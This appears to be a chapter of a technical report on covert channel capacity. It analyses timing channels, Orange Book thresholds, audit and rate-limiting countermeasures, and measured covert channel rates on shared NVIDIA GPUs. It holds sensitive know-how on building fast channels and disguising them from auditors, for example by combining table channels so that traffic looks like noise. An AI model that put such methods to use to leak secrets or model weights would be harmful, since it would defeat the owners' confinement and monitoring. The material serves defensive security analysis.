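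Analysts of real systems have mostly made pessimistic assumptions about capacity. Gligor reports that other processes can reduce a channel's capacity by up to 75%, but the reduction depends on the type of system and its load. He therefore recommends calculating the maximum as if only the sender and receiver were running. He also treats the time they need to synchronise as negligible, because an analyst cannot predict which method they have agreed on.

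Millen's figures are in bits per trial, and converting them to bits per second is complicated because the result depends on how often Y reads. If Y reads very often, X usually has no time to act between readings, so most trials carry almost no information. Each trial may carry a full bit if Y reads very rarely, but there are then few trials per second. The conversion is harder still for the many covert channels in which the length of a trial depends on what the sender does.

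### Channels that signal by duration

*Simple Timing Channels* (Moskowitz and Miller, 1994) gives the example of a chess program that responds in 1 millisecond when one person is playing and in 2 milliseconds when more than one is. The receiver keeps playing and times the responses. The sender joins in to send a long symbol and stays out to send a short one. An earlier paper by Moskowitz and Miller credits Millen with this scheme, in which one symbol is twice as long as the other. For now, we assume there is no noise, so the receiver always identifies the symbol correctly.

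The two symbols take different amounts of time, so multiplying bits per symbol by a fixed number of symbols per second no longer works. Shannon's solution is to count messages. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t milliseconds. Each one begins with either a short symbol, which leaves t − 1 milliseconds for the rest, or a long one, which leaves t − 2. Therefore

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2).

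Let N(t) be the number of different messages that last t milliseconds. N(0) and N(1) are both 1, and each later value is the sum of the previous two, which gives 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. There are 89 messages of 10 milliseconds, so choosing one conveys log₂ 89 = 6.48 bits, or 0.648 bits per millisecond. There are 10,946 messages of 20 milliseconds, and the rate rises to 0.671 bits per millisecond. The channel's capacity is the limit of log₂ N(t)/t as t grows.

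To find it, suppose that N(t) grows like A·xᵗ for some fixed A and x. Substituting this into the equation and dividing by A·xᵗ gives

x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1.

The only positive solution is x = 1.618, the golden ratio. For large t the number of bits is close to t·log₂ x, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618 = 0.694 bits per millisecond, or 694 bits a second.

The same argument works for any set of durations t₁, t₂, …, tₖ. The capacity is log₂ x, where x is the positive solution of x^(−t₁) + x^(−t₂) + … + x^(−tₖ) = 1. Moskowitz and Miller gave a new proof of this result and corrected a detail in Shannon's. If the durations are 2 and 4, for example, no message takes an odd amount of time, so N(t) is zero whenever t is odd and log₂ N(t)/t has no ordinary limit. Capacity is then the value that the peaks of log₂ N(t)/t approach. Lowe (2004) later gave a more general definition of covert channel capacity based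 on a similar count, the number of behaviours of one user that another can tell apart.

A sender who used both symbols equally often would send one bit every 1.5 milliseconds on average, or 667 bits a second. To reach 694 bits a second, the sender must use the short symbol more often. The best frequency for a symbol of duration t is x⁻ᵗ, which here gives 61.8% short symbols and 38.2% long ones. On average, each symbol then carries 0.959 bits instead of one, but takes 1.382 milliseconds instead of 1.5.

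If the sender can also cause a delay of 3 milliseconds, the capacity rises to 879 bits a second. If the delay can be any whole number of milliseconds, the equation becomes an infinite series with the solution x = 2, and the capacity is 1,000 bits a second. An analyst who considers only two delays will therefore underestimate the capacity of a channel whose sender can cause more.

Moskowitz and Miller found this problem in a published analysis of a database. Mathur and Keefe had described a channel in which an update takes either four or five units of time, and had argued that using just two symbols, each as short as possible, gives the highest rate. With a unit of 1 millisecond, this scheme has a capacity of 223 bits a second. Moskowitz and Miller showed that if the sender can delay the update by further whole units, the capacity can approach 465, more than twice as much. (They also attribute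 Mathur and Keefe's slightly lower figure of 218 to rounding.)

Noise complicates the calculation but does not change its form. For a memoryless channel whose symbols vary in duration, the capacity in bits per second is the maximum of the mutual information per symbol divided by the average symbol duration. Suppose an unrelated player is active during a random tenth of the chess program's responses. A fast response still proves that the sender was inactive, but a slow response may now be due to the other player. Moskowitz, Greenwald and Kang (1996) analysed this type of channel, in which noise affects only one of two symbols and the symbols differ in duration, in *An Analysis of the Timed Z-channel*. In the chess example, maximising the ratio gives the equation 0.697x⁻¹ + x⁻² = 1, and the capacity falls from 694 to 493 bits per second.

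### Two channels in Secure Xenix

In the chess example a symbol always takes the same time. In an operating system, the time often also depends on the previous bit, because the sender and receiver may have to undo its effects. Millen published a method for this case in 1989. Gligor applies it to two channels in Secure Xenix, a security-enhanced version of UNIX, on an IBM PS/2 personal computer.

One of them uses the inode table, which has a limited size and holds an entry for each file in use. When the table is full, an attempt to open another file fails. The sender and receiver first fill all but the last entry. To send a 1, the sender makes sure the table is full, and to send a 0, it makes sure one entry is free. The receiver then tries to open a file. If it succeeds, it closes the file so that the entry is free for the next bit.

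Opening a file takes 12 milliseconds and closing one takes 0.2. For every bit, the processor also has to switch from the sender to the receiver and back, which takes 3 milliseconds each way. To send a 1 after a 1, the sender does nothing because the table is already full, and the receiver makes one failed attempt to open a file, so the bit takes 18 milliseconds. To send a 1 after a 0, the sender must first open a file itself, so the bit takes 30 milliseconds.

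Write T₀₁ for the time needed to send a 1 after a 0, and similarly for the other three combinations. Let N₀(t) be the number of messages of duration t that can follow a 0, and N₁(t) the number that can follow a 1. Counting by the first bit, as before, gives two equations:

N₀(t) = N₀(t − T₀₀) + N₁(t − T₀₁)

N₁(t) = N₀(t − T₁₀) + N₁(t − T₁₁).

Suppose again that both numbers grow like xᵗ, with constants A₀ and A₁. The equations become A₀(1 − x^(−T₀₀)) = A₁x^(−T₀₁) and A₁(1 − x^(−T₁₁)) = A₀x^(−T₁₀). Multiplying them together and cancelling the constants leaves

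(1 − x^(−T₀₀))(1 − x^(−T₁₁)) = x^(−(T₀₁ + T₁₀)).

The capacity is log₂ x, where x is the largest solution. For the inode table, x is 1.03356, which gives a capacity of 0.04763 bits per millisecond, or 47.63 bits per second.

Gligor compares this with an informal method that he and Tsai published in 1988. It assumes that all four combinations are equally common and that each transmission carries one bit, so it divides 1 by the average of the four times. For the inode table, the average is 21.15 milliseconds, which gives a rate of 47.28 bits per second. The two methods nearly agree because three of the four times are almost equal.

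The other channel is the UNIX directory channel from the previous section. A file in the directory stands for a 1 and an empty directory for a 0. If the receiver removes the directory, it has to create it again for the next bit. Successful removal takes 180 milliseconds and creation takes 260, but a failed removal takes 3,020. The extra time is probably a deliberate delay, since Gligor mentions that designers sometimes slow down the error returns that such channels depend on.

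| | Inode table | Directory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 after 0 | 18.2 ms | 446 ms |
| 1 after 0 | 30 ms | 3,056 ms |
| 0 after 1 | 18.4 ms | 468 ms |
| 1 after 1 | 18 ms | 3,026 ms |
| Informal estimate, bits a second | 47.28 | 0.572 |
| Capacity printed in the guide, bits a second | 47.63 | 0.512 |
| Capacity recalculated from these times, bits a second | 47.63 | 0.744 |

The guide's capacity for the directory channel, 0.512 bits a second, is too low. Capacity is the maximum rate over all ways of using a channel, so it can't be lower than the 0.572 bits a second that the informal method gives for one of those ways, with zeros and ones equally common. The four times are consistent with the durations that Gligor lists for the individual operations, and the solution he prints, x = 1.00051598, satisfies the equation, so the error is in the last step. The base-2 logarithm of x is 0.000744, which gives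 a capacity of 0.744 bits a second. The natural logarithm gives 0.516, close to the printed figure, so someone may have used the wrong logarithm and rounded along the way.

The corrected capacity is 30% above the informal estimate. A higher figure is expected because a 1 takes about seven times as long to send as a 0, so the best code uses a 1 only about a fifth of the time. Each symbol then carries 0.73 bits instead of 1, but takes just under a second on average instead of 1.75 seconds. Delaying one kind of response therefore slows the channel by less than the informal estimate implies, because the sender can use a code that rarely triggers the delay. Gligor makes this general point and prefers Millen's method partly because of it, although his printed figures for this example show the opposite.

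Both results also depend on the measured times. Gligor writes that a failed attempt to open a file always takes less time than a successful one, but the calculation for the inode table uses 12 milliseconds for both. If the failed attempt is faster, the capacity is somewhat higher than 47.63. In most UNIX systems, between ten and forty different operations can set or read a given channel variable, and the analyst has to find the fastest ones that work. For example, the UNIX call that changes a file's size is faster when it enlarges the file than when it shrinks it, but only shrinking changes the number of free disk blocks, so only the slower use can send a signal through that number.

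The same operations also appear slower on a machine with less memory, because the system has to move more data to and from disk. Gligor recommends measuring the switching time perhaps a hundred thousand times and taking the minimum, since other processes can lengthen any single switch. A capacity calculated this way applies to one configuration of one machine and has to be recalculated when the hardware changes.

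### Several channels at once

If a sender and receiver can use ten independent channels of 90 bits a second each simultaneously, their total capacity is 900 bits a second. Gligor suggests estimating the effect of parallel use by adding up the individual capacities and setting the time for switching between processes to zero. The Orange Book, the US standard that his guide explains, does not require analysts to consider such combinations, but he recommends that they do. Parallel use matters more on a GPU than on a machine from the 1980s, because a GPU has many copies of the same structure. The Tesla K40C described earlier has 15 SMs, each with eight cache sets in its constant cache, so a sender present on all of them has 120 places to put a bit.

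Adding capacities can give too high a total, for example when two channels depend on the same link to memory and one slows down the other. It can also give too low a total if the channels have the same source of noise. For example, a third user of two of Millen's flip machines might always flip both or neither, each with probability one half. Each machine alone then has a capacity of zero, but a receiver who compares the two bits cancels out the third user's flips, so the sender can transmit one bit per trial. A neighbour's job on a GPU could plausibly disturb several caches and queues at once in this way. Calculating each capacity without noise before adding them, as Gligor recommends, avoids this underestimate.

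The relevant figure for confinement is the residual capacity, which is the combined capacity of all channels after every countermeasure is in place. A limit on each channel bounds this figure only if the number of channels is also known.

### Measured rates are lower bounds

The measured speed of a working covert channel, corrected for errors, is a lower bound on the channel's capacity. If an experiment sends 1,000 bits a second and a tenth of them are wrong, the formula for the binary symmetric channel gives 531 reliable bits a second. This correction assumes that errors are independent and equally likely for 0 and 1. If errors come in bursts, the capacity may be higher, because a receiver that notices a burst can trust the remaining bits more. The formula does not cover bits that the receiver misses altogether. A missing bit shifts all later bits by one place, so the sender and receiver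 must use part of their rate to stay synchronized.

The experiment gives only a lower bound on the capacity, because another sender might use more delays, as in the database example, a better code, as with the Secure Xenix directory, or a faster operation that the experimenter never tried. The 44 megabits a second that Han and Talbot reached on an H100 is therefore a minimum for that GPU under those conditions. An upper bound requires an argument about everything the sender could do, which depends on the same complete description of the system that Lampson thought nobody could provide. Researchers raise the lower bound each year by publishing faster attacks. A slow attack is weak evidence that a channel is safe.

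### Short secrets

Capacity is a long-run average rate, so it can understate how quickly a channel leaks a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a noiseless channel that becomes slower with use. The first bit takes one clock tick to send, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is n/(2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick, which approaches zero as n grows. The channel therefore has zero capacity, but it still delivers its first four bits without error in 15 ticks.

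How well zero capacity protects a secret depends on the secret's length. If a tick is a microsecond, such a channel takes about a second to send 20 bits and nearly 13 days to send 40, and it would not deliver a 128-bit key in any practical length of time. Their other example, a channel that carries 100 bits perfectly in its first tick and only noise afterwards, is worse and also has a capacity of zero.

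Capacity can also overstate how quickly a short message can be sent reliably. Codes that come close to capacity on a noisy channel usually work on long blocks of data. A sender with only ten bits to transmit cannot use such a code, and may need more time than the capacity suggests.

Moskowitz and Kang therefore propose a small message criterion, to be used together with capacity. It defines the leak an owner will tolerate by the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to get out, and its fidelity, meaning how much of it arrives correctly. An owner might refuse any system that can leak ten bits within an hour with 90% fidelity, but accept one that needs a month to do so. The owner can tighten the criterion for more sensitive data. Moskowitz and Kang do not propose values for length, time and fidelity, and these cannot be calculated from the capacity, because they depend on what the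 secret is worth and how quickly it goes out of date.

Fidelity is the hardest of these to judge, because a damaged secret may still be useful. If a 128-bit key arrives with four wrong bits in unknown positions, its fidelity is about 97%. There are 10,668,000 possible sets of four positions, and a computer can try that many keys very quickly. A prompt with a few wrong letters may be usable without repair.

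In his guide, written a year earlier, Gligor calls a channel "transient" if it carries a fixed amount of data and then stops working. He notes that transient channels seem irrelevant because capacity applies only to channels that can continue indefinitely, but he makes an exception if the amount of data is large. Moskowitz and Kang's examples suggest comparing the amount with the length of the secret instead, since 100 bits is very little of a file but most of a 128-bit key.

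## The Orange Book's limits of 100, 1 and 0.1 bits per second

Moskowitz and Kang let each owner decide how much leakage is too much. Eleven years earlier, the US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* had given three figures for general use. Most people call it the Orange Book, after the colour of its cover. The department's Computer Security Center issued it in August 1983, and the department reissued it as a standard, with a few changes, in December 1985.

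The Orange Book set out a scale for rating the security of computers that handle classified information. In the foreword to the second edition, the Department of Defense (1985) describes the book's purpose as providing technical criteria and evaluation methods to support the department's own evaluation and approval of systems. Vendors built commercial products to meet the criteria, and evaluators checked whether they did. The scale had four divisions, from D (lowest) to A (highest), with numbered classes such as B2 within them.

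### What classes B2, B3 and A1 required

The requirements for covert channels begin at class B2. Systems in this class are multilevel, meaning they hold data at several levels of secrecy and have some users who are allowed to see only part of it. The hardware and software that keep the levels apart form the trusted computing base (TCB). Class B1 systems also separate levels, but their developers did not have to look for covert channels, and Proctor and Neumann say such a system would probably have many.

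For B2, the developer must search thoroughly for covert storage channels and determine the maximum capacity of each, by measurement or engineering estimate. The TCB must be able to record the events that a sender and receiver would cause by using those channels. The developer must also document the results of the search, the trade-offs involved in restricting the channels, and the capacity of any known storage channel whose use the audit mechanism cannot detect. If the developer has slowed a channel, the test documents must show how well this worked.

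Class B3 extends the search to timing channels, although its audit requirement still mentions only storage channels. It also requires the TCB to notify the security administrator immediately when suspicious events pass a threshold and, if they continue, to take the least disruptive action that stops them. For A1, the developer must use formal methods, meaning mathematical analysis of the system's specification, and must justify every known channel that remains, but informal techniques are still enough for identifying timing channels. The Orange Book was therefore least strict about timing channels, which matter most on a GPU.

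None of these requirements contains a number.

### The three figures and the reasons for them

The figures come from *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a separate section near the end of the book meant to give developers an idea of what counts as a "high" capacity. The guideline begins with the problem that many techniques for slowing a covert channel also slow the machine for its legitimate users, so developers need to know when a channel is slow enough.

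Under the guideline, a capacity above 100 bits a second is high, because many computer terminals ran at about that rate. A system can hardly be called secure if secrets can leak from it as fast as a common device prints its normal output. At eight to ten bits per character, 100 bits a second is ten to twelve characters a second. Mullen's demonstration on Multics, which ran at teletype speed, was probably close to this rate.

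The Orange Book calls a capacity below 1 bit per second acceptable "in most application environments" because every multilevel system has some slow channels that are deeply ingrained in its design, and removing them could be very expensive.

The lowest limit is for auditing. The Orange Book acknowledges that some systems cannot eliminate every channel of 1 bit per second or more and still perform acceptably. But recording the use of such channels does not slow the system, and it lets administrators detect and respond to a serious leak. The TCB should therefore be able to audit, wherever possible, any channel that may exceed 0.1 bits per second. This is a reason to audit, but not a reason to start at a tenth of the rate already accepted. One possible reason for the lower threshold is a margin of safety, since developers may underestimate a channel's capacity.

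The table shows what each rate means for a 128-bit key, a common length today, and for a channel that runs all day.

| Capacity | Meaning in the guideline | Time to leak a 128-bit key | Leak in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bits a second | "high" above this rate | 1.3 seconds | 1.08 megabytes |
| 1 bit a second | acceptable in most settings below this rate | 2 minutes 8 seconds | 10.8 kilobytes |
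| 0.1 bits a second | should be auditable above this rate | 21 minutes 20 seconds | 1.08 kilobytes |

Readers have often mistaken these figures for requirements. Proctor and Neumann, for instance, write that the design of a B2 system must avoid all storage channels faster than 1 bit a second. The text of class B2 contains no such rule, but it refers the developer to the guideline right after the requirement to measure each channel, which may explain the confusion. A vendor who found a storage channel of 50 bits a second, measured it, documented it and made it auditable would have met the written requirements for B2, although an evaluator might well have objected.

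### Elimination, rate limiting and audit

The 1993 guide by Gligor, which the National Computer Security Center published as NCSC-TG-030, describes three ways for a vendor to handle a known channel. The vendor can eliminate the channel, limit its rate (which the guide calls bandwidth limitation), or leave it open and audit its use. The first two correspond to Lampson's two answers.

A designer can eliminate a channel by ending the sharing that causes it. If programs at two secrecy levels draw memory from one pool, a program at the higher level can send a bit by using up the pool. Giving each level a fixed part of the memory, called spatial partitioning, closes this channel, but memory may then sit unused at one level while programs at the other run short. Other partitions have only minor drawbacks. For example, UNIX programs exchange messages through named objects, and Gligor reports that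 each level can have its own set of names without a significant loss of performance.

Processors cannot divide up a shared memory bus in the same way, but programs at different secrecy levels can take turns using it. Gligor suggests a dispatcher that runs programs simultaneously only if they have the same secrecy level. This wastes little processor time when related programs run at the same level, but if four programs at four different levels are waiting on a four-processor machine, three processors must stand idle. Gligor would therefore let administrators switch this mode on and off.

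The guide's examples of rate limiting use noise and delay. Most systems of the time numbered new processes consecutively, so a receiver could start two processes and tell from their numbers whether the sender had started one in between. Gligor puts the capacity of this channel at 10 to 500 bits a second in most systems. Picking unused numbers at random instead can make the capacity negligible, with little effect on legitimate programs.

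Delays work best on channels that exhaust a resource, because the system can delay only the error message, which legitimate programs seldom receive. They work badly on channels that use process numbers, because every program that starts a process would have to wait. Gligor advises vendors to make the delays adjustable, because the same operating system may later run on a faster machine, where the old delay would leave the channel too fast. Administrators also need to find out how much each delay slows their users' work.

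Auditing works by deterrence, since people may avoid a channel if they expect administrators to find out. For this to work, the audit record must reliably show that someone used the channel and identify the sender and receiver, without implicating innocent users. The Orange Book required only that the TCB be able to audit channels, so an administrator could leave auditing switched off. Gligor says this somewhat limits the deterrent effect.

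### Why audit often fails

The inode table channel from the previous section shows how hard it is to meet these conditions. The receiver reads a bit by trying to open a file, which other programs also do all the time. A typical audit record of the time listed the process, the file, their secrecy levels, the type of event and whether it succeeded. It did not include how full the inode table was, so an auditor could not tell a signal from ordinary work.

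A failed attempt gives the auditor more information than a successful one, but not always enough. A UNIX program that tries to create a file gets the same error whether the system has run out of inodes or of entries in a separate table of open files, so the auditor may not know which channel was in use. The record may not identify the sender either, because the sender opens a file to take the last free entry and the receiver opens one to test whether an entry is free.

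Adding the state of each table to the record helps, and Gligor reports that he and Shieh found ways to do this for Secure Xenix. But a careful sender and receiver can still disguise a message. Suppose a call checks table A and then table B. If it fails because B is full, the receiver learns that A was not full, although the failure concerns only B. By combining channels in this way, they can make their traffic look like long runs of zeros or ones. An auditor would normally dismiss such runs as noise, because no other recorded pattern looks clearly meaningless.

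An auditor who detects a leak can estimate how many bits got out but usually can't tell what they were, because the sender can encrypt the message first. The record then looks much the same whether it contains a stolen key or random bits, so the owner has to assume that the sender leaked the most valuable data it could reach.

All of this concerns storage channels. Gligor considers audit impractical for some timing channels, such as those in which processors compete for a bus or for memory. The cache exchange on a GPU is a channel of this type. To audit it, the chip would have to record individual loads, and the sender's loads are ordinary requests for its own data. Audit therefore offers little protection against the tampered library unless the sender and receiver use operations slow and rare enough to record.

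### The guide's objections to the figures

Gligor turns the Orange Book's guideline into a general policy with two limits, *b* and *B*, which correspond to the Orange Book's figures of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. Channels slower than *b* are acceptable. Storage channels faster than *b* should be auditable, and administrators should audit them. Channels faster than *B* are a significant threat, and the vendor should eliminate them or slow them to *B* wherever possible.

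He then writes that these values "are not justified based on any specific policy". He says their only basis is that countermeasures can hurt performance, that 1 bit per second is acceptable in most environments, and that a channel as fast as an old terminal seems out of place in a secure system.

His main objection is that the threat depends on how an organisation uses the system, which the vendor and the evaluator cannot know in advance. He would leave both limits to the accreditor, the official who approves a particular installation. A channel of 1,000 to 10,000 bits a second may be acceptable on a machine that processes only Secret and Top Secret data and cannot leak any of it below the Secret level, but unacceptable on one that also serves people with much lower clearances. The rented share of a GPU is an extreme case, because the recipient has no clearance and can be anywhere on the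 internet.

A channel's speed is also a poor guide to how likely an attacker is to use it. Gligor compares a processor-scheduling channel, which may reach 5 to 300 bits per second, with the much slower UNIX directory channel. The directory channel is easier to use, because background programs disturb the scheduler and the sender has little control over it. But an auditor can recognise the use of a noiseless channel more reliably, so a cautious attacker may prefer a noisy one.

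The Orange Book's limits apply to each channel separately, so a system with fifty channels of 0.9 bits per second each would stay within the 1-bit limit even if the channels together could leak 45 bits per second.

### Satellite images and session keys

Gligor's Example 19 applies this reasoning to two installations. The first processes classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 × 512 points of 8 bits each, or 2,097,152 bits, and an application uses up to 10,000 images. The system has a covert channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the Orange Book's threshold for a high rate.

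At 10,000 bits a second, one image of 2,097,152 bits takes about 210 seconds to leak. Gligor rounds this to 200 seconds, which gives 18 images an hour, or less than 0.2% of the collection. At the unrounded rate, the whole collection would take 24 days. He concludes that the threat is negligible, partly because an audit would very probably detect a channel that had to run for so long. He says *b* could be 10,000 bits a second or even higher in this installation.

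That conclusion is too relaxed. If *b* is 10,000, a channel of this speed no longer has to be auditable, so the owner cannot rely on an audit to find it. The percentage also matters only if the images are valuable as a collection, as crop images may be, because estimating a country's harvest takes many of them. But a sender who knows which image matters can deliver it in three and a half minutes. The machine may also hold other secrets, such as a 64-bit key, which would leak through the same channel in 6.4 milliseconds. Gligor partly recognises this, noting that information about the source of the images may be more highly classified and that trusted software may need to process it separately.

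In the other installation, the system generates 64-bit encryption keys that last for one login session, or about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, for which the Orange Book does not call for auditing, leaks such a key in 64 / 0.1 = 640 seconds. The attacker can then use the key for the remaining 98% of the session. An auditor who studies the records later may well miss such a short transmission, and Gligor thinks an auditor is even less likely to catch it while it happens.

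He therefore proposes a limit of 0.002 bits a second, at which the key takes at least eight hours to leak. In general, if an attacker needs *m* bits within a time *T*, the capacity must stay below *m*/*T*. Here *m* is 64 and *T* is 28,800 seconds, which gives about 0.0022 bits a second. The two limits in this example differ by a factor of five million.

Even 0.002 bits a second is too high if the attacker can guess part of the key. After eight hours at that rate, the receiver has 57 of the 64 bits, which leaves only 128 keys to try. An attacker who can test a trillion keys needs only 24 bits from the channel, which takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Protecting the key from this attacker for the whole session would require a capacity below 24 / 28,800, or about 0.0008 bits a second. Testing a trillion keys was much harder in 1993 than it is now, so Gligor had more reason to ignore guessing.

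The calculation also assumes that the key is useless once the session ends. If someone has recorded the encrypted traffic, the key will still decrypt it years later. A sender that kept a copy could finish leaking the key the next day, so a limit based on eight hours would only delay the attacker. The system would also have to ensure that the sender keeps no copy of the key, as required by Lampson's first rule that a confined program must be memoryless.

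### Which of the reasons still hold

The comparison with terminals made some sense in 1983, but common devices are now so much faster that it no longer helps set a limit. An ordinary network cable carries a billion bits a second. If the threshold for "high" had risen accordingly, the 44 megabits a second that Han and Talbot measured on an H100 would be well below it, even though a channel that fast can leak a 128-bit key in 3 microseconds.

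The argument from performance has held up better, since slowing a channel still tends to slow legitimate work. But how much a countermeasure slows the system doesn't show how much harm the leak would do. Proctor and Neumann suspect that the guideline accepted slow channels only because every multilevel system at the time had some. They also think developers tacitly make the mistake of assuming that a channel too hard to eliminate must be too hard to exploit.

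In their example, a channel carries one bit every 1,000 seconds, and each bit has a 25% chance of being wrong. The sender keeps repeating the answer to a single yes-or-no question, and after about five hours the receiver can be 99% sure of it. The formula for the binary symmetric channel gives a capacity of 0.00019 bits per second, about 500 times lower than the Orange Book's lowest figure. If one such answer is enough to do serious damage, hardly any limit is low enough unless the answer stops being secret almost at once.

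The reasoning in Example 19 still applies because it depends on the secret rather than the technology of the time, although the numbers that go into it change. Suppose a 128-bit key also has to last eight hours, and the attacker can again test a trillion keys. The attacker then needs 88 bits from the channel, so the limit is 88 / 28,800 = 0.003 bits per second, nearly four times the figure for the 64-bit key. The same calculation gives a very different result for model weights, which are many orders of magnitude larger than a key.

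### What replaced the figures

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, replaced the Orange Book. Common Criteria (2022) is a catalogue of requirements, and authors choose the ones they need for a particular product or type of product. Four of its entries deal with covert channels, which it calls "illicit information flows". The mildest sets a maximum capacity for specified types of flow. A stricter entry also requires the system to prevent some types altogether, and the strictest allows no illicit flows at all. The fourth requires the system to monitor flows that exceed a maximum capacity.

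CC:2022 keeps all three methods from Gligor's guide but omits the Orange Book's figures. Wherever an entry mentions a maximum capacity, it has a blank for the author to fill in. The CCMB, which maintains the standard, issued corrections to this edition in October 2025 in its *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)*.

US federal agencies choose security measures from a NIST catalogue, *Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5* (2020). Under control SC-31, an organisation identifies possible covert channels and estimates their maximum bandwidth. According to the accompanying guidance, this analysis is worthwhile where information could flow between security domains without authorisation, for example in a system that holds export-controlled information and connects to outside networks. A GPU cluster fits this description if one tenant's job holds secrets and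 another tenant has an internet connection.

But agencies do not have to apply SC-31 by default. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the control is in none of the Low, Moderate and High baselines, the standard sets of controls that agencies start from. Even an agency with a high-impact system analyses covert channels only if it, or some other rule, adds the control.

According to Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis*, an optional enhancement requires an organisation to reduce the maximum bandwidth of the covert channels it has identified to "organization-defined values". The guidance in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth* adds that completely eliminating covert channels, especially timing channels, is usually impossible without a significant loss of performance. Lipner had reached much the same view in 1975.

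Neither catalogue includes a numerical limit in 2026, though national rules for classified systems or a particular contract may still contain one. Leaving the figure blank fits Gligor's argument that only someone who knows the installation can choose it. But it also lets an operator fill in a careless figure, such as 50 megabits a second. A tenant who learns that a cluster limits its covert channels still has to ask what the limit is, and whether it applies to each channel or to all of them together.

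## How fast covert channels on a shared GPU are

To set a limit on covert channels, an operator needs to know how fast they are without countermeasures. On GPUs that two programs use at the same time, researchers reached about 4 megabits a second in 2017, 24 in 2021 and 44 in 2026. The 2026 rate is 440,000 times the 100 bits a second above which the Orange Book classed a channel's bandwidth as high.

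### Why throughput hardware makes a good channel

The main reason for these rates is that a GPU contains many copies of the same parts. Suppose the sender and receiver are both present on one SM and can exchange R bits a second through its L1 cache. If they are also both present on a second SM, they can exchange another R bits a second there at the same time, because each SM has its own L1 cache. With N such units, and a probability e that a bit is wrong, the total capacity is

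C = N × R × (1 − H(e)).

The last factor corrects for errors in a binary symmetric channel. A hundred units that each carry 10,000 bits a second without errors together carry 1 megabit a second. The formula is exact only if the units do not interfere with each other, and the experiments below show how close they come to meeting that condition.

The delays on a GPU are also large and regular. On the Tesla K40C, Naghibijouybari and colleagues measured 49 clock cycles for a read from the L1 constant cache when the receiver's data was still there, and 112 when the sender had pushed it out. Han and Talbot found even more regular delays in the units that check whether data is in an SM's L1 cache. A single load instruction can access 32 cache lines, which the hardware distributes over four lookup units. On the A100, such a load takes 39 cycles if the lines are spread evenly and 63 if they all go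 to the same unit, with exactly one extra cycle for each additional line in the busiest unit. Another program's load on the same SM has to wait for these lookups to finish.

Finally, every thread can read a fine-grained clock, because each SM in an NVIDIA GPU has a register that counts cycles. Ahn, Kim and colleagues measured these counters on a V100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU from 2017, in *Network-on-Chip Microarchitecture-based Covert Channel in GPUs* (2021). The counters of two neighbouring SMs differed by fewer than five cycles on average, whereas a trip to the L2 cache takes 200 to 250. The sender and receiver can therefore divide time into slots and send one bit in each, without exchanging signals to stay synchronised. An earlier channel, built by Naghibijouybari and colleagues in 2017, reserved two of the eight cache sets on each SM for such signals.

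A covert channel's speed may depend a good deal on the clock it uses. Ahn and colleagues could not reproduce their channel on AMD's GPUs, partly because the compute units' own clocks are not synchronized. The units also share a clock, but it ticks only 10 to 100 million times a second, and they expected a channel using it to be much slower.

### From 4 to 24 megabits a second

The 2017 experiment shows how parallelism speeds up the channel. Naghibijouybari and colleagues first used a single cache set on each SM and relaunched both programs for every bit, which gave 42 kilobits a second on the K40C. Keeping the programs running and synchronizing them through the cache raised this to 75. Sending six bits at once, through six cache sets, raised it to 285, an increase of only 3.8 times, probably because the reads compete for the same connection to the cache. Running the exchange on all 15 SMs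 in parallel then gave 4.25 megabits a second, about 15 times as much, with no errors.

They also built a channel from the units that compute functions such as sines. On the K40C, competing for these units raised the receiver's latency only from 18 to 24 cycles, and one channel carried 24 kilobits a second. Warps on different schedulers barely affect each other, so the sender could transmit four bits at once, one through each of an SM's four schedulers, and reach 84 kilobits a second. Using all the SMs raised the rate to 1.2 megabits a second.

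Using cache sets in parallel helped less in the second-level constant cache, which all the SMs share. It has 16 sets, but the rate rose at most eightfold. Combining different resources also gave less than the sum of their separate rates. On the K40C, the L1 constant cache carried 42 kilobits a second and the arithmetic units carried 24, but together they carried 56.

By 2021, Ahn and colleagues had found a faster channel outside the SMs. The V100 has 80 SMs in 40 pairs, and each pair shares a link to the on-chip network. When programs on both SMs of a pair wrote to memory continuously, each took twice as long as it would have alone. Moving one program to any other SM removed the delay. The slowdown grew in proportion to the neighbour's traffic, so the receiver could measure how much the sender was writing.

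One pair carried about 1 megabit a second with almost no errors. All 40 together carried about 24 megabits a second, or 0.6 per pair. The rate per pair fell partly because the sender needed five memory operations for each bit, instead of four, to keep errors negligible. Ahn and colleagues ran both programs in a single process, as Naghibijouybari and colleagues had done. They then repeated the test with separate processes under MPS and got the same high rate. They also replicated their findings on a V100 rented from Amazon's cloud.

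The sender and receiver can be in different pairs. The V100 also groups its SMs into six larger clusters, each with a shared path to the L2 cache. Ahn and colleagues signalled through one of these paths at about 800 kilobits a second, and through all six at just under 4 megabits a second with about 3% errors. A scheduler that only keeps two tenants off the same SM, or even the same pair, would still leave a channel about as fast as the best one of 2017.

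### 44 megabits a second on an H100

In the most recent of the three experiments, from November 2026, Han and Talbot returned to resources inside the SM. They tested three generations of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs and ran the sender and receiver as separate processes under MPS, with one of each on every SM. Their best channel used the L1 cache's lookup units, and fewer than 1% of bits were wrong.

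| Experiment | GPU | Shared resource | How the programs shared the GPU | Units × rate per unit | Total rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2017 | K40C | L1 constant cache | one process | 15 × 0.28 Mbit/s | 4.25 Mbit/s | none |
| Ahn and colleagues, 2021 | V100 | link from a pair of SMs to the network | one process; repeated under MPS | 40 × 0.6 | about 24 | negligible |
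| Han and Talbot, 2026 | V100 | L1 lookup units | MPS | 80 × 0.25 | 20 | below 1% |
| | A100 | L1 lookup units | MPS | 108 × 0.25 | 27 | below 1% |
| | H100 | L1 lookup units | MPS | 132 × 0.33 | 44 | below 1% |

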